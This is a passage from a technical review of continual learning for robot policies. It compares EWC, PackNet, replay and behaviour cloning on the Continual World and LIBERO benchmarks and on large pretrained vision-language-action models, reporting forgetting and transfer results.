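| Joint training | | | 0.51 | |
| Joint training, normalised rewards | | | 0.65 | |

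Fine-tuning learned the tasks almost as well as PackNet but then forgot nearly all of them. Its final score was 0.05, the same as a policy would get if it could do only the last of the 20 tasks.

EWC and PackNet both kept what they learned. PackNet's final success was 0.20 higher than EWC's, and about 0.18 of that gap was already there when training on each task ended. EWC's penalty protected the old tasks but left the policy less able to learn new ones, and the uniform penalty had the same effect more strongly. PackNet learned well even though each task could keep only 5% of the weights, or about 10,000, partly because each new task also used all the weights frozen for earlier ones.

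The ranking didn't depend on the task sequence. Over 20 random orders of the ten tasks, PackNet averaged 0.72 and EWC 0.53. In a sequence of 30 different tasks, PackNet reached 0.70, EWC 0.44, and both replay and fine-tuning 0.04. However, EWC's final success on CW10 varied with task order, from 0.66 in the standard order to 0.46 and 0.48 in two others.

Wołczyk and colleagues also tested A-GEM, a version of Gradient Episodic Memory that needs less computation. Its final score was 0.07, and it forgot almost as much as fine-tuning. They suggest that gradients in reinforcement learning may be too noisy for A-GEM's corrections to work.

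### Why keeping everything failed

Perfect Memory never empties the buffer, which holds 20 million steps by the end of CW20. Both the actor and the critic train on random draws from it, which should approximate joint training. The main problem was that the policy barely learned the tasks, succeeding on only 19% of attempts just after training on each one.

Wołczyk and colleagues suspected that the critic was the cause. They applied EWC and PackNet only to the actor, so the critic could overwrite its estimates for old tasks, which the robot no longer needed. Replay doesn't allow this separation because the old steps in the buffer also train the critic. The critic then has to estimate future rewards for up to 20 tasks at once, and it gets no new experience on the old tasks to correct its errors.

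Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) later provided more direct evidence in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* by varying how strongly EWC protected the critic while keeping its protection of the actor fixed. On CW10, final success was 0.66 with no protection for the critic and fell to 0.55 at a strength of 0.001, 0.27 at 1 and 0.12 at 100.

They also trained new networks on the second task of a pair while keeping the first task's data in the buffer. Averaged over 100 pairs of tasks, forward transfer was −0.82, so the old data made learning much slower than training on the second task alone. The networks were new, so rigid weights from earlier training can't explain the result.

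The critic may not be the only cause, since Perfect Memory also dilutes the new data. If every stored step is equally likely to be drawn, the new task's share of the buffer averages about 2.5% during the 20th task. That is about 13 steps in a batch of 512, whereas the other methods train on 128 steps from the current task. Larger batches helped, since replay never scored above 0.05 with 128 steps per batch. Dilution explains the experiment with pairs less well, because new data would have made up about 31% of the draws on average.

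*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) tested agents that learned to predict what happens after each action. On Continual World, most of the baseline agents' predictions for old tasks got worse as they learned new ones, but those of the agent with perfect memory did not. The correct prediction for a stored step never changes, whereas the critic's target changes because it depends on what the current actor would do. The review *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also notes that old data are difficult to use for replay when the current policy behaves very differently from the one that produced them.

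Replay can nevertheless work with a critic. In *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022) trained both the actor and the critic on old as well as new experience. They gave each network a recurrent memory of the robot's recent states, actions and rewards, from which the agent had to infer its task. On CW10, this agent outperformed the other replay and fine-tuning agents they tested. On a harder sequence of 20 different tasks, with half as much practice on each, it matched an equivalent agent trained on all the tasks together, when at least 20% of every batch came from the current task.

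Across Caccia and colleagues' runs, success was lower when gradients varied more within a batch (a correlation of −0.75) and when the critic's estimates were less stable (−0.81). These correlations fit the suspicion about the critic, though poor learning could also have made its estimates unstable. The runs had lower success than those in the original benchmark, so they don't show whether recurrent replay would beat PackNet.

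### Replaying actions instead of rewards

Wołczyk and colleagues (2022) found a simpler solution: replay the actor's past behaviour without constraining the critic. At the end of each task, the program saves 10,000 states from the buffer, together with the actor's distribution over actions in each state. While the robot learns later tasks, a penalty keeps the actor's distributions in those states close to the saved ones. This is behaviour cloning with the robot's earlier policy as the demonstrator, and it resembles the cloning term in CLEAR.

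The method ended CW20 with a success rate of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for PackNet and 0.09 for Perfect Memory in the same study. It stored only 1% as many steps as Perfect Memory. Its forgetting was 0.02, and its forward transfer was 0.36, twice PackNet's 0.18. On CW10, cloning and PackNet both reached a success rate of 0.84.

Cloning the critic's outputs as well as the actor's made the results worse. In tests on pairs of tasks, forward transfer was 0.37 when only the actor was cloned and −0.04 when both networks were. The failure of Perfect Memory is therefore evidence against training a critic on a large, undifferentiated store of old rewards, but only weak evidence against replay in general. A policy that learns from demonstrations has no critic, so this problem does not arise.

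### Little benefit from seeing a task again

Forward transfer was lower in the second round of CW20 than in the first for every method, even though the robot was returning to tasks that EWC and PackNet had preserved. It fell from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet. For EWC, the per-task results average about 0.02 in the first round and −0.39 in the second.

The design of the benchmark explains part of this. The program treats the second visit as a new task, with an untrained output layer, an empty buffer and another 10,000 random actions. The old output layer may still work well, but the program doesn't use it. A real robot with the same information could keep using its old policy.

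Wołczyk and colleagues measured the effect of these resets by training on the same task twice in a row. Average forward transfer was only 0.38 under the standard procedure, and using one output layer for both rounds of training made no difference. With a single output layer, keeping the buffer raised transfer to 0.58, and skipping the random actions raised it to 0.61.

The critic contributes most to forward transfer. In the 2022 tests on pairs of tasks, reusing only the first task's critic gave a forward transfer of 0.20, compared with 0.06 for the actor and 0.09 for using the old policy to explore. Reusing all three gave 0.35, almost exactly their sum. EWC and PackNet therefore protect the actor, which the robot needs to perform old tasks, but leave unprotected the network that helps most in learning the next one. Protecting the critic would not solve the problem, since every attempt in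 these studies made learning worse or left it unchanged.

To estimate how much transfer was possible, Wołczyk and colleagues measured forward transfer between every pair of tasks, $\mathrm{FT}(t_j,t_i)$. For each task in the sequence, they took the value for the most helpful earlier task:

$$\mathrm{RT}=\frac1N\sum_{i=2}^{N}\max_{j<i}\mathrm{FT}(t_j,t_i).$$

This reference was 0.46 for CW20. A method could exceed it by combining knowledge from several tasks, but the best methods tested in 2021, fine-tuning and PackNet, reached only 0.20 and 0.19.

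In 2022, Wołczyk and colleagues exceeded the old reference for forward transfer with ClonEx-SAC, which adds better exploration to behaviour cloning. When a new task begins, the robot tries the output layers of all earlier tasks and collects its first data with the one that earns the most reward. Forward transfer on CW20 rose to 0.54 and final success to 0.87. They also raised the reference to 0.55 by recalculating it to allow for better exploration. Most of the gain came from the repeated tasks, for which a suitable old policy already existed. On CW10, which has no repeated tasks, the new exploration raised transfer only from 0.41 to 0.44.

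The same change raised EWC's final success on CW20 from 0.60 to 0.71 and its forward transfer from −0.14 to 0.28, while PackNet's success rose only from 0.80 to 0.82. About half of EWC's original disadvantage against PackNet therefore came from how the robot explored. A penalty that held the weights too tightly can explain only the rest.

### Three tasks in a row

In a shorter experiment to isolate the effect of an intervening task, Wołczyk and colleagues chose eight sequences of three tasks, A, B and C, in which A was good preparation for C and B was not. On average, forward transfer to C was 0.57 when the robot learned only A first, and 0.06 when it learned only B first. A method that preserved what the robot learned from A should score about 0.57 even with B in between.

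| Method, learning A, then B, then C | Average forward transfer to C |
|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| PackNet | 0.19 |
| EWC | 0.08 |
| Replay (Perfect Memory) | −0.74 |

Fine-tuning kept the most benefit from the first task, although it does nothing to protect what was learned there. In one sequence, the robot learned to close a window, press a handle and then unplug a peg. When the peg task came directly after the window task, transfer was 0.80. With the handle task in between, transfer was still 0.79 for fine-tuning but fell to 0.11 for PackNet and 0.06 for EWC.

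A policy can thus forget how to perform a task while its weights remain a good starting point for a related one, which resembles the "savings" that psychologists measured. The result also shows a drawback of PackNet's masks. The third task has to use B's frozen weights along with A's, and Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that this may be enough on its own to reduce transfer.

### Newer methods on the same tasks

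The strongest recent result on CW20 comes from *Continual Policy Consolidation for Lifelong Robot Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate "teacher" policy for each task. A single "student" policy then learns the tasks in sequence without reinforcement learning, by imitating recordings of the teachers.

The student combines all three approaches to reducing forgetting. It replays less than 10% of the old recordings, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible. Its layers contain several small subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to some of them. When all the experts in a layer are heavily used, the program adds more. At first only the router and the new experts are trained. Then the router is frozen, and all the experts are trained on new and replayed data while the rest of the network stays fixed. Because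 this training can change the old experts, replay is still needed to preserve what they learned.

The student reached 0.91 on CW10 and 0.93 on CW20, with almost no forgetting on either. Separate networks for each stage also reached 0.93. In a further test on 25 Meta-World tasks in five groups, the student finished at 69% and the teachers averaged 82%. Forgetting stayed below 5% on average in both evaluations.

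In the 25-task test, replay mattered more than new experts, which made replay more effective but did almost nothing by themselves. Replay without new experts ended at 57%, and success on earlier tasks fell by 11 points. New experts without replay ended at 28%, little better than fine-tuning at 26%, and success on earlier tasks fell by 51 points.

He and colleagues caution that their scores don't imply equal practice time. The 25 teachers used 103 million steps in total, or about four million per task, compared with one million in Continual World. The next table therefore compares the methods' results but not their learning efficiency. The scores for SSDE, a 2025 method that allocates sparse parts of a network to each task, are those listed by He and colleagues.

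| Method | How it learned the sequence | CW10 | CW20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, 2021 | Reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| PackNet, 2021 | Reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| ClonEx-SAC, 2022 | Reinforcement learning with cloning | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| SSDE, 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Continual Policy Consolidation, 2026 | Imitation of teachers | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| EWC in the 2026 study | Imitation of teachers | 0.17 | 0.18 |

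The two EWC rows differ sharply. EWC came second in 2021, but on the same ten tasks in the 2026 imitation study it did hardly better than fine-tuning, which scored 0.12 and 0.18. The student network in the 2026 study differed in several ways, and a penalty that was too weak could produce the same result. The network also used one output layer for all tasks, but this probably explains only a small part of the drop. When Wołczyk and colleagues removed the separate output layers in 2021, EWC's forgetting on CW10 rose from 0.03 to 0.14, compared with 0.69 in the 2026 study. The comparison suggests that how a policy learns can matter as much as the tasks. In the LIBERO experiments with human demonstrations, replay also ranked above EWC.

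Other recent studies use a revised version of the tasks. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept the CW20 sequence but switched to version 2 of Meta-World because version 1 had faults, including that a single observation did not always contain all the information that determined what would happen next. Reward functions also differ between versions of Meta-World, which affects what the critic must learn. Scores on the newer tasks therefore can't be compared directly with the 2021 table.

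*Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be. On Meta-World, PackNet scored 0.25, modulating masks over a fixed network scored 0.33, and the paper's own method scored 0.46. Learning from scratch, the reference for zero forward transfer, scored 0.42. All of these scores are far below PackNet's original 0.80. The experiments also reset the critic for every task, which discards the component that had contributed most to transfer in 2022.

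The method of Hu and colleagues represents each task as a vector of changes to a shared set of base weights. A new task starts from a learned mixture of the old vectors and adds one of its own:

$$\theta_k=\theta_{\text{base}}+\sum_{j<k}\alpha_j v_j+v_k,\qquad \sum_{j<k}\alpha_j=1.$$

When the number of vectors exceeds a limit (eight for Meta-World), the program averages the two most similar. This helps with learning new tasks but doesn't by itself preserve old policies. Across Meta-World and two Atari games, the method averaged 0.75 in the main comparison, but the final policy alone averaged only 0.40 on all the tasks. On one of the games, its forgetting was 0.45, compared with 0.04 for PackNet. Its high scores therefore seem to depend on saving a policy for each task.

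PackNet did better in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where it reached 0.70 on one of three Meta-World sequences, again without forgetting, though its forward transfer was −0.11. A method from the same paper reached 0.87 on one of the sequences, with forgetting of 0.01.

The name of a task sequence is no longer enough to identify the experiment. *Trust Region Continual Learning as an Implicit Meta-Learner* (2026) uses CW10, but its policy learns each task from 2,500 demonstrations by a scripted expert rather than by trial and error. Anyone comparing scores has to check the version of the tasks, the source of the training data and whether each task has its own policy.

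### What the benchmark leaves out

The policies in the original experiments receive exact positions, in the same format for every task, instead of camera images. They therefore don't have to learn to recognise a bowl or a drawer, and can't forget how to. Forgetting in the visual layers of a robot policy could affect many tasks at once, but Continual World doesn't measure it.

The 12 numbers also don't indicate which task the robot should perform, so the experimenters supply that information, which suits PackNet particularly well. The experimenters also give PackNet the number of tasks in advance, which nobody would know for a robot that learns for years.

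CW20 has only ten distinct tasks, and the 30-task sequence still fits inside one small network. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that testing what happens when a network runs out of capacity, a particular concern for PackNet, would take much longer sequences. They also warn that results may depend on soft actor-critic. The critic is one reason they might, since not every learning algorithm has one. In the 2022 study, cloning the critic's outputs as well as the actor's lowered final success on CW10 from 0.82 to 0.48 at the highest strength tested.

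## Simulated learning from demonstrations: the LIBERO experiments

The policies in LIBERO learn by behaviour cloning, so they have no critic to interfere with replay. Liu and colleagues compared the three families of methods on LIBERO in 2023 and found that replay was one of the two best. PackNet usually came first, as it had in Continual World, but EWC scored below sequential fine-tuning.

### Tasks, policies and settings

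LIBERO has 130 simulated manipulation tasks, built from descriptions of everyday human activities. Each of three ten-task suites varies one thing. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and only their positions distinguish them. In LIBERO-Object, every task has a different object to pick up and put in a basket. LIBERO-Goal keeps the same objects in the same layout and changes the goal, for example from opening a drawer to turning on the stove. The other 100 tasks vary all of these together. Ten of them, which take longer to complete, form LIBERO-Long (also called LIBERO-10), and the remaining 90 are for pretraining.

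Human operators recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by remote control. The policy receives camera images, the positions of the arm's joints and gripper, and the written instruction, which a pretrained language model converts into a list of numbers. The rest of the policy learns from scratch. In the main comparison, a convolutional network processes the images and a transformer combines the last ten time steps. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, which tested the same kind of policy in 2026, gives its size as about 15 million weights.

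The researchers trained the policy for 50 passes through each task's demonstrations. They tested it 20 times before training and 20 times after every five passes, then carried the best of these 11 checkpoints forward to the next task. They ran every combination with three random seeds.

Replay stored up to 1,000 examples per task. In the 2026 study's interpretation, each example is a single time step, and 1,000 of them make up 15–20% of a task's data. PackNet kept 25% of the available weights for each task and then retrained them for another 50 passes. EWC used a strength $\lambda$ of 50,000 and a single running average of the Fisher values from all earlier tasks, as LIBERO's documentation, *Lifelong Learning Algorithms*, describes.

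### The 2023 results

| Method | Goal: FWT | Goal: NBT | Goal: AUC | Spatial: AUC | Object: AUC | Long: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Replay | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| EWC | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| PackNet | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Joint training | | | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

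Fine-tuning had the highest forward transfer on every suite, so all three forms of protection against forgetting made new tasks harder to learn. PackNet had the highest AUC of the sequential methods on three suites and even beat joint training on Object. On Long, replay had a higher AUC than PackNet because PackNet learned the new tasks poorly, with a forward transfer of 0.22 compared with 0.48 for replay.

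The AUC also shows how much skill survived. A policy that lost each task completely as soon as the next one began would still get some credit for its success during training. If its forward transfer were the same on all ten tasks, its AUC would be

$$\mathrm{FWT}\times\frac{1}{10}\Big(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1{10}\Big)\approx 0.29\times\mathrm{FWT}.$$

For fine-tuning on Goal this gives 0.23, and the measured AUC was 0.22, so almost nothing survived.

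### Why EWC scored so low

On Goal, EWC apparently learned the early tasks, forgot them, and learned the later ones less and less well. By the same formula, it would have had an AUC of 0.09 if it had forgotten everything, but the measured value was only 0.06. Any retained skill would raise the AUC, so the shortfall must come from tasks late in the sequence, which count most in the AUC. EWC's negative backward transfer of 0.48, well below fine-tuning's 0.82, therefore doesn't mean that it protected the old tasks.

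The 2026 study recommends a normalised NBT that divides each drop by the success rate just after learning, so that complete forgetting always scores 1. In its experiments, a small replay policy with only ten stored examples per task lost nearly everything it had learned on both Goal and Long, but its unnormalised NBT was 0.80 on Goal and 0.35 on Long. The Long score was lower because the policy had only reached a success rate of 0.37 there.

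Liu and colleagues found that EWC sometimes had the lowest behaviour-cloning loss of the three methods but still a poor success rate, while replay could have the highest loss and succeed more often. A low loss doesn't guarantee success because small errors can compound.

The running average of Fisher values may have contributed too. After each task, the published formula gives the old average a weight of 0.9 and the new values 0.1. If the average starts with the first task's values, that task still has 43% of the weight while the robot learns the tenth, compared with 5% for the second task and 10% for the ninth. The penalty would then hold the policy close to the first task's solution and barely protect the others. Raising $\lambda$ would protect the later tasks better but would also tighten the hold on the network weights learned for the first.

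Later studies kept the same strength but got very different results. *Task-agnostic Lifelong Robot Learning with Retrieval-based Weighted Local Adaptation* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) took its baseline settings from LIBERO. At the end of the sequence, EWC's average success was between 0% and 2.6% on four sets of tasks. A policy that could reliably do only the last of ten tasks would score about 10%, so EWC had mostly failed to learn even that one.

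EWC did much better when Raghavan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) reran LIBERO-Goal in *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* They started every method from the same pretrained policy and made only ten passes through each task's data. With the same $\lambda$ of 50,000, EWC finished with an average success of 27%, compared with 8% for fine-tuning. A pretrained policy may need smaller weight changes, which would keep it closer to the region where EWC's quadratic approximation holds. Shorter training would have a similar effect, and the experiment does not separate the two.

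None of these three studies describes a search for a better penalty strength. *SPREAD* (2026) also lists EWC as a baseline on three LIBERO suites, but its figures match the 2023 figures exactly, so they probably come from the original paper and aren't independent evidence. EWC's poor LIBERO results therefore apply to one setting of the penalty, and a tuned version might do better.

### How much replay still forgets

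Replay retained far more than fine-tuning, but its NBT was still 0.34 on Goal and 0.43 on Object. The 2026 study repeated the Goal experiment with three buffer sizes and three small policies. The third policy in the table generates its actions by diffusion.

| Stored time steps per task | Convolutional network: NBT | Vision transformer: NBT | Diffusion policy: NBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (about 0.2% of the data) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
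| 100 (about 2%) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 (about 20%) | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

With 1,000 stored steps, the first policy's result is close to the 0.34 that Liu and colleagues measured three years earlier. Half of the training examples came from the buffer, whatever its size, so the improvement down the table comes from more varied stored data, not more frequent rehearsal.

A small buffer also raises the risk of memorising the stored examples. A task has roughly 5,000 time steps, and replay draws one old example for every new one. With a buffer of 1,000 examples, 50 passes through the second task's data therefore require about 250,000 draws, an average of about 250 per stored example.

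### PackNet's limits

PackNet's NBT of 0.06 on Goal may not reflect any forgetting. Liu and colleagues computed all scores before the retraining stage, so the drop includes any performance lost to pruning. Choosing the best checkpoint also inflates the starting score. For example, if five checkpoints each have a true success rate of 70%, the best result from 20 attempts at each will average just over 80%. A later test of the same, unchanged policy would then show a drop of about 10 points. This bias affects every method but matters most for those with low NBT.

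On Long, the researchers conjecture that PackNet had too few weights left for each task. With 75% pruning, the tenth task trains only 7.5% of the network. PackNet's forward transfer was low even before the researchers pruned the weights for each task, which fits this explanation. However, when they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides each image into patches and compares them, PackNet's forward transfer rose from 0.22 to 0.36. Its AUC was 0.34, compared with 0.25 for replay. The 2026 study lists both kinds of policy at about 15 million weights, so the number of free weights can't be the whole explanation.

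Yang and colleagues tested PackNet on 20 tasks, each in a different scene. It averaged 82% success on the first eight and zero on each of the other twelve. They attribute this to the shrinking supply of free weights, but the collapse was sudden. If they used LIBERO's pruning rate, PackNet trained 13% of the network on the eighth task and reached 88% success, then trained 10% on the ninth and never succeeded. Task difficulty can't fully explain the collapse either, because replay reached 83% on one of those twelve tasks. A fault in the implementation could also produce this pattern, though the paper gives no direct evidence of one.

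### Architecture, task order and pretraining

The choice of network could matter as much as the method. Liu and colleagues also tested a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next instead of processing ten steps together. On Goal, it lowered replay's AUC from 0.49 to 0.26 and PackNet's from 0.75 to 0.11. PackNet's NBT with this network was 0.37, surprisingly high for a method that freezes old weights. Either pruning did damage that retraining could not repair, or the implementation left some of the recurrent weights unprotected.

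With replay, the convolutional policy did better than the vision transformer on every suite except Object, where the things to recognise vary most.

Liu and colleagues ran replay and PackNet on five different task orders. Results varied with the order for both methods, but the differences were statistically significant only for PackNet. PackNet's results had also depended on task order in Mallya and Lazebnik's image experiments.

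Pretraining on the 90 extra tasks could make performance on Long worse. One likely reason is that the pretrained policies had learned little that was useful. The paper reports that after joint training on the 90 tasks, none of the three networks succeeded more than 5% of the time on any of the nine tasks that involve putting a grocery item in a basket. Three of the ten tasks in Long require the robot to put two such items in a basket. The negative result therefore applies to this particular pretraining, and is weak evidence about much larger models trained on more varied data.

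### Why the ranking differs from reinforcement learning

The absence of a critic is enough to explain why replay did better on LIBERO than in Continual World, even without any effect from the different tasks. Replay also worked in Continual World when the robot rehearsed its earlier actions and replay was not applied to the critic.

EWC's fall from second place is harder to explain. Learning to interpret images is unlikely to be the main problem, even though LIBERO policies have to do it and the Continual World policies, which received exact positions, did not. Yang and colleagues used image encoders pretrained on video and text, apparently without changing them. This should have helped if changes in the visual layers caused the failure, but EWC still finished near zero.

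LIBERO tasks also share one output layer, but removing the separate output layers in Continual World had only a modest effect on EWC. Poor tuning is still a plausible explanation, and so is a mismatch between EWC's penalty and behaviour cloning. Either could also explain EWC's poor result in the imitation study by He and colleagues.

PackNet ranked high in both benchmarks, but it did not consistently beat replay, even on LIBERO-Goal. In the rerun by Raghavan and colleagues, replay finished at 59% and PackNet at 53%. Pruning 75% of a pretrained network may discard useful knowledge, and ten passes may be too few to repair the damage. Replay may also have had an unusual advantage, because the paper gives its memory as 1,000 demonstrations and the whole suite has only 500. If that figure is literal, the robot kept every demonstration. The adapter library of Lei and colleagues had the best result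 in the rerun, 81% with no measured forgetting.

### Reviewing a task before performing it

Yang and colleagues wanted a robot to manage without the task labels that PackNet needs, so they rewrote each instruction in many different ways and let the robot retrieve relevant experience when it needed it. Their method adds a review stage to ordinary replay:

1. While learning the sequence, the robot stores eight demonstrations per task and replays them.
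2. Before performing a task, it makes ten trial attempts.
3. It retrieves the eight stored demonstrations that best match the current camera image and instruction.
4. It compares the failed attempts with these demonstrations, finds where they diverge, and gives those moments more weight.
5. It trains a copy of the policy on the retrieved demonstrations for 20 passes and uses the copy for the task.

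To choose demonstrations, the program adds the distance between image encodings, $D_v$, to the distance between instruction encodings, $D_l$, with adjustable weights:

$$D=\alpha_vD_v+\alpha_lD_l.$$

The instruction gets twice the weight of the image on LIBERO-Goal, where all the scenes look alike, and half the weight of the image on LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Object. After reviewing a task, the robot returns to the original policy, so the review can't harm its performance on other tasks.

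The table gives average success after the whole sequence. PackNet received task labels and the other two methods did not.

| Tasks | Replay | Replay with review | PackNet, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.7% | 39.8% | 53.2% |
| Object | 56.5% | 62.3% | 73.7% |
| Goal | 52.3% | 62.3% | 66.3% |
| 20 different scenes | 34.1% | 45.2% | 32.9% |

Weighting moments of failure more heavily added only one or two points, so most of the gain came from retrieving the right demonstrations and training on them. On Goal, a weaker language encoder often retrieved demonstrations of the wrong task, but training on the retrieved demonstrations could still help when only about three in eight were correct.

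The improvement could mean that the policy still held the old skill in some form, or that eight demonstrations are enough to learn a good deal from scratch. For comparison, Yang and colleagues pretrained a policy on LIBERO's 90 extra tasks and then trained it for 20 passes on all the demonstrations of the target task. It did worse than replay with review on all three ten-task suites, which suggests that earlier experience of the task helped. But the pretrained policy also learned through small adapters, which may account for some of the difference.

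The 2026 study found less sign of surviving knowledge in small policies. It took the image and language layers of a policy that had since been trained on another task, and measured how many steps the policy needed to regain its best performance on the old one. On three suites, this took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many steps as learning the task the first time. It was faster only on Goal, where it took a third of the original steps. Yang and colleagues' policy had pretrained encoders and had been replaying old demonstrations throughout, so it probably had more knowledge left to recover.

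Review also has a practical drawback. The robot has to attempt the task ten times, detect its own failures and then train before it can start work. In a simulator, a failed attempt uses only computing time, but a physical robot could break the bowl it is supposed to stack.

### Success without following the instruction

Liu and colleagues replaced the written instructions with labels such as "Task 5" and found no significant difference in performance. Replay's AUC on LIBERO-Long was 0.33 with labels and 0.32 with instructions. The policies were apparently using the instructions only to tell the tasks apart, so a high success rate on old tasks doesn't prove that a policy understands its instructions.

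Raghavan and colleagues tested this more directly by rewording the instructions after training. At the end of the sequence, replay's success rate on Goal fell from 59% with the original wording to about 40% with paraphrases. PackNet lost only about one percentage point, but it received the task's identity separately, so it could load the right mask whatever the wording.

The researchers then changed one part of the instruction, such as the action or the target, to ask for a different goal in the same scene. Replay policies achieved the new goal without also completing the old one in 12% of attempts, and PackNet policies in 8%. The adapter library did best, at 22%. PackNet still carried out the original task in 43% of attempts. When the instruction was impossible to follow in the scene, the arm started moving anyway in 83–92% of attempts across the methods.

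In some of these failures, the robot may have understood the request but been unable to carry it out. Raghavan and colleagues also tested the policies with changed goals only after the final task, so they can't tell whether the policies had lost the ability to follow instructions or never had it.

### Limits of the benchmark

LIBERO's standard sequences have only ten tasks, all from one suite, so they can't show how well replay works when only a few demonstrations of each old task are left. The one 20-task experiment raises doubts about PackNet but doesn't resolve them. Each experiment used three seeds, so small differences between methods are uncertain, especially since changing the task order can alter the results.

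The procedure for choosing checkpoints would be hard to reproduce outside a simulator. Testing 11 checkpoints 20 times each takes 220 attempts per task, more than four times the number of demonstrations. Without that selection, a robot would have to use the policy it had when training ended, and the published scores don't show how much worse that would be.

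## Large pretrained policies trained on new demonstrations in simulation

The small policies in the LIBERO experiments had to learn almost everything about seeing and moving from 50 demonstrations per task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is built from a vision-language model that has already learned from images and text on the internet. Its developers add an *action head*, which turns the model's internal features into short sequences of robot actions, and usually then train the result on large collections of demonstrations from many different robots. Such a policy should be able to recognise a bowl and interpret "put the bowl on the stove" before its first LIBERO demonstration, so a new task may require smaller changes to its weights.

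### How much replay a pretrained policy needs

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* tested this in March 2026 with Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, two VLAs with about three billion weights each, 200 times as many as the study's small policies. Each model learned the ten tasks of a LIBERO suite in sequence, with the same replay procedure as the small policies.

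With 1,000 stored steps per task (about 20% of the data), negative backward transfer (NBT) averaged −0.016 for Pi0 and 0.027 for GR00T across four suites, compared with 0.245 for a small transformer policy. The table lists LIBERO-Long, whose tasks differ most from one another, separately from the average of the other three suites.

| Stored steps per task | Pi0 | GR00T | Small transformer | Pi0, Long | GR00T, Long | Small transformer, Long |
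|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.2%) | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 100 (2%) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 (20%) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The VLAs' advantage is clearest with 100 stored steps. On the first three suites, their NBT was between 0.1 and 0.2, while the three small policies scored about 0.5. On Long, GR00T's success rate fell by more percentage points than the small transformer's, but only because it started higher. GR00T succeeded 85% of the time just after learning a task and lost about three fifths of that, while the transformer had reached only 40% and lost nearly all of it. With ten stored steps, the VLAs also forgot most of what they had learned.

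Pi0's negative score on Long means its performance on old tasks improved by about seven points while it learned new ones. The paper treats this as positive backward transfer. Extra practice could also explain the improvement, because Pi0 succeeded in only 56% of attempts when it moved on from a task, and replay then trained it further on that task.

### Pretrained policies still forget without replay

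The resistance to forgetting depends on replay. On LIBERO-Object, both VLAs lost most of their skills under sequential fine-tuning, and EWC barely helped.

| Method | Pi0: success | Pi0: NBT | GR00T: success | GR00T: NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.910 | 0.696 | 0.964 | 0.752 |
| EWC | 0.910 | 0.608 | 0.826 | 0.766 |
| Replay, 1,000 steps per task | 0.898 | −0.007 | 0.962 | 0.004 |

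The paper describes the success columns only as "average task success rate", but they must measure success on each task just after the policy has learned it. They can't measure success at the end of the sequence, because a policy whose success rates fall by an average of 0.70 after it learns each task can't finish with an average of 0.91. Subtracting NBT from success gives a rough estimate of how well the policy still performs old tasks, which is about 0.2 for either model under sequential fine-tuning and about 0.9 or more with replay.

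EWC made GR00T worse at learning new tasks without reducing its forgetting. On Long, it lowered NBT by only 0.02 for Pi0 and 0.03 for GR00T.

Two other studies found the same with Cosmos Policy, a pretrained *world-action model* with two billion weights that predicts future camera images as well as actions. Govind, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays*, and Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFAR*, trained it on six tasks from a LIBERO suite together and then on the other four one at a time. With EWC, the policy lost between 83% and 99.9% of its original success on old tasks, always within five percentage points of sequential fine-tuning. None of the three papers describes tuning the penalty strength, so the doubt about EWC's results with small LIBERO policies applies here too.

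Govind and colleagues also fine-tuned Pi0.5, a later model in the Pi0 series, on LIBERO-Goal without replay. The model lost 88% of its success on old tasks, compared with 100% for Cosmos Policy. Pretraining on more robot data helped only a little.

### Is pretraining the cause?

Besides being pretrained, Pi0 is far larger than the small transformer and was trained with a quarter of the learning rate and at most about a third as many examples per task. To separate the effect of pretraining from these differences, the study of Pi0 and GR00T compared three versions of Pi0 with the same architecture but different starting weights. The results are averages over Spatial, Object and Goal, with 1,000 stored steps per task.

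| Pi0's pretraining | Success just after learning | NBT |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text and robot data | 0.863 | −0.032 |
| Images and text only | 0.899 | 0.016 |
| None | 0.655 | −0.039 |

The version without pretraining forgot as little as the others, but it was much worse at learning the tasks, particularly on Spatial, where it succeeded 53% of the time compared with 89% for the fully pretrained version. Having learned less, it had less to forget, but this can't fully explain the result because on Goal it reached 74%, close to the pretrained version's 78%, and still forgot almost nothing. A large network can therefore keep its skills without pretraining when the buffer holds a fifth of the data.

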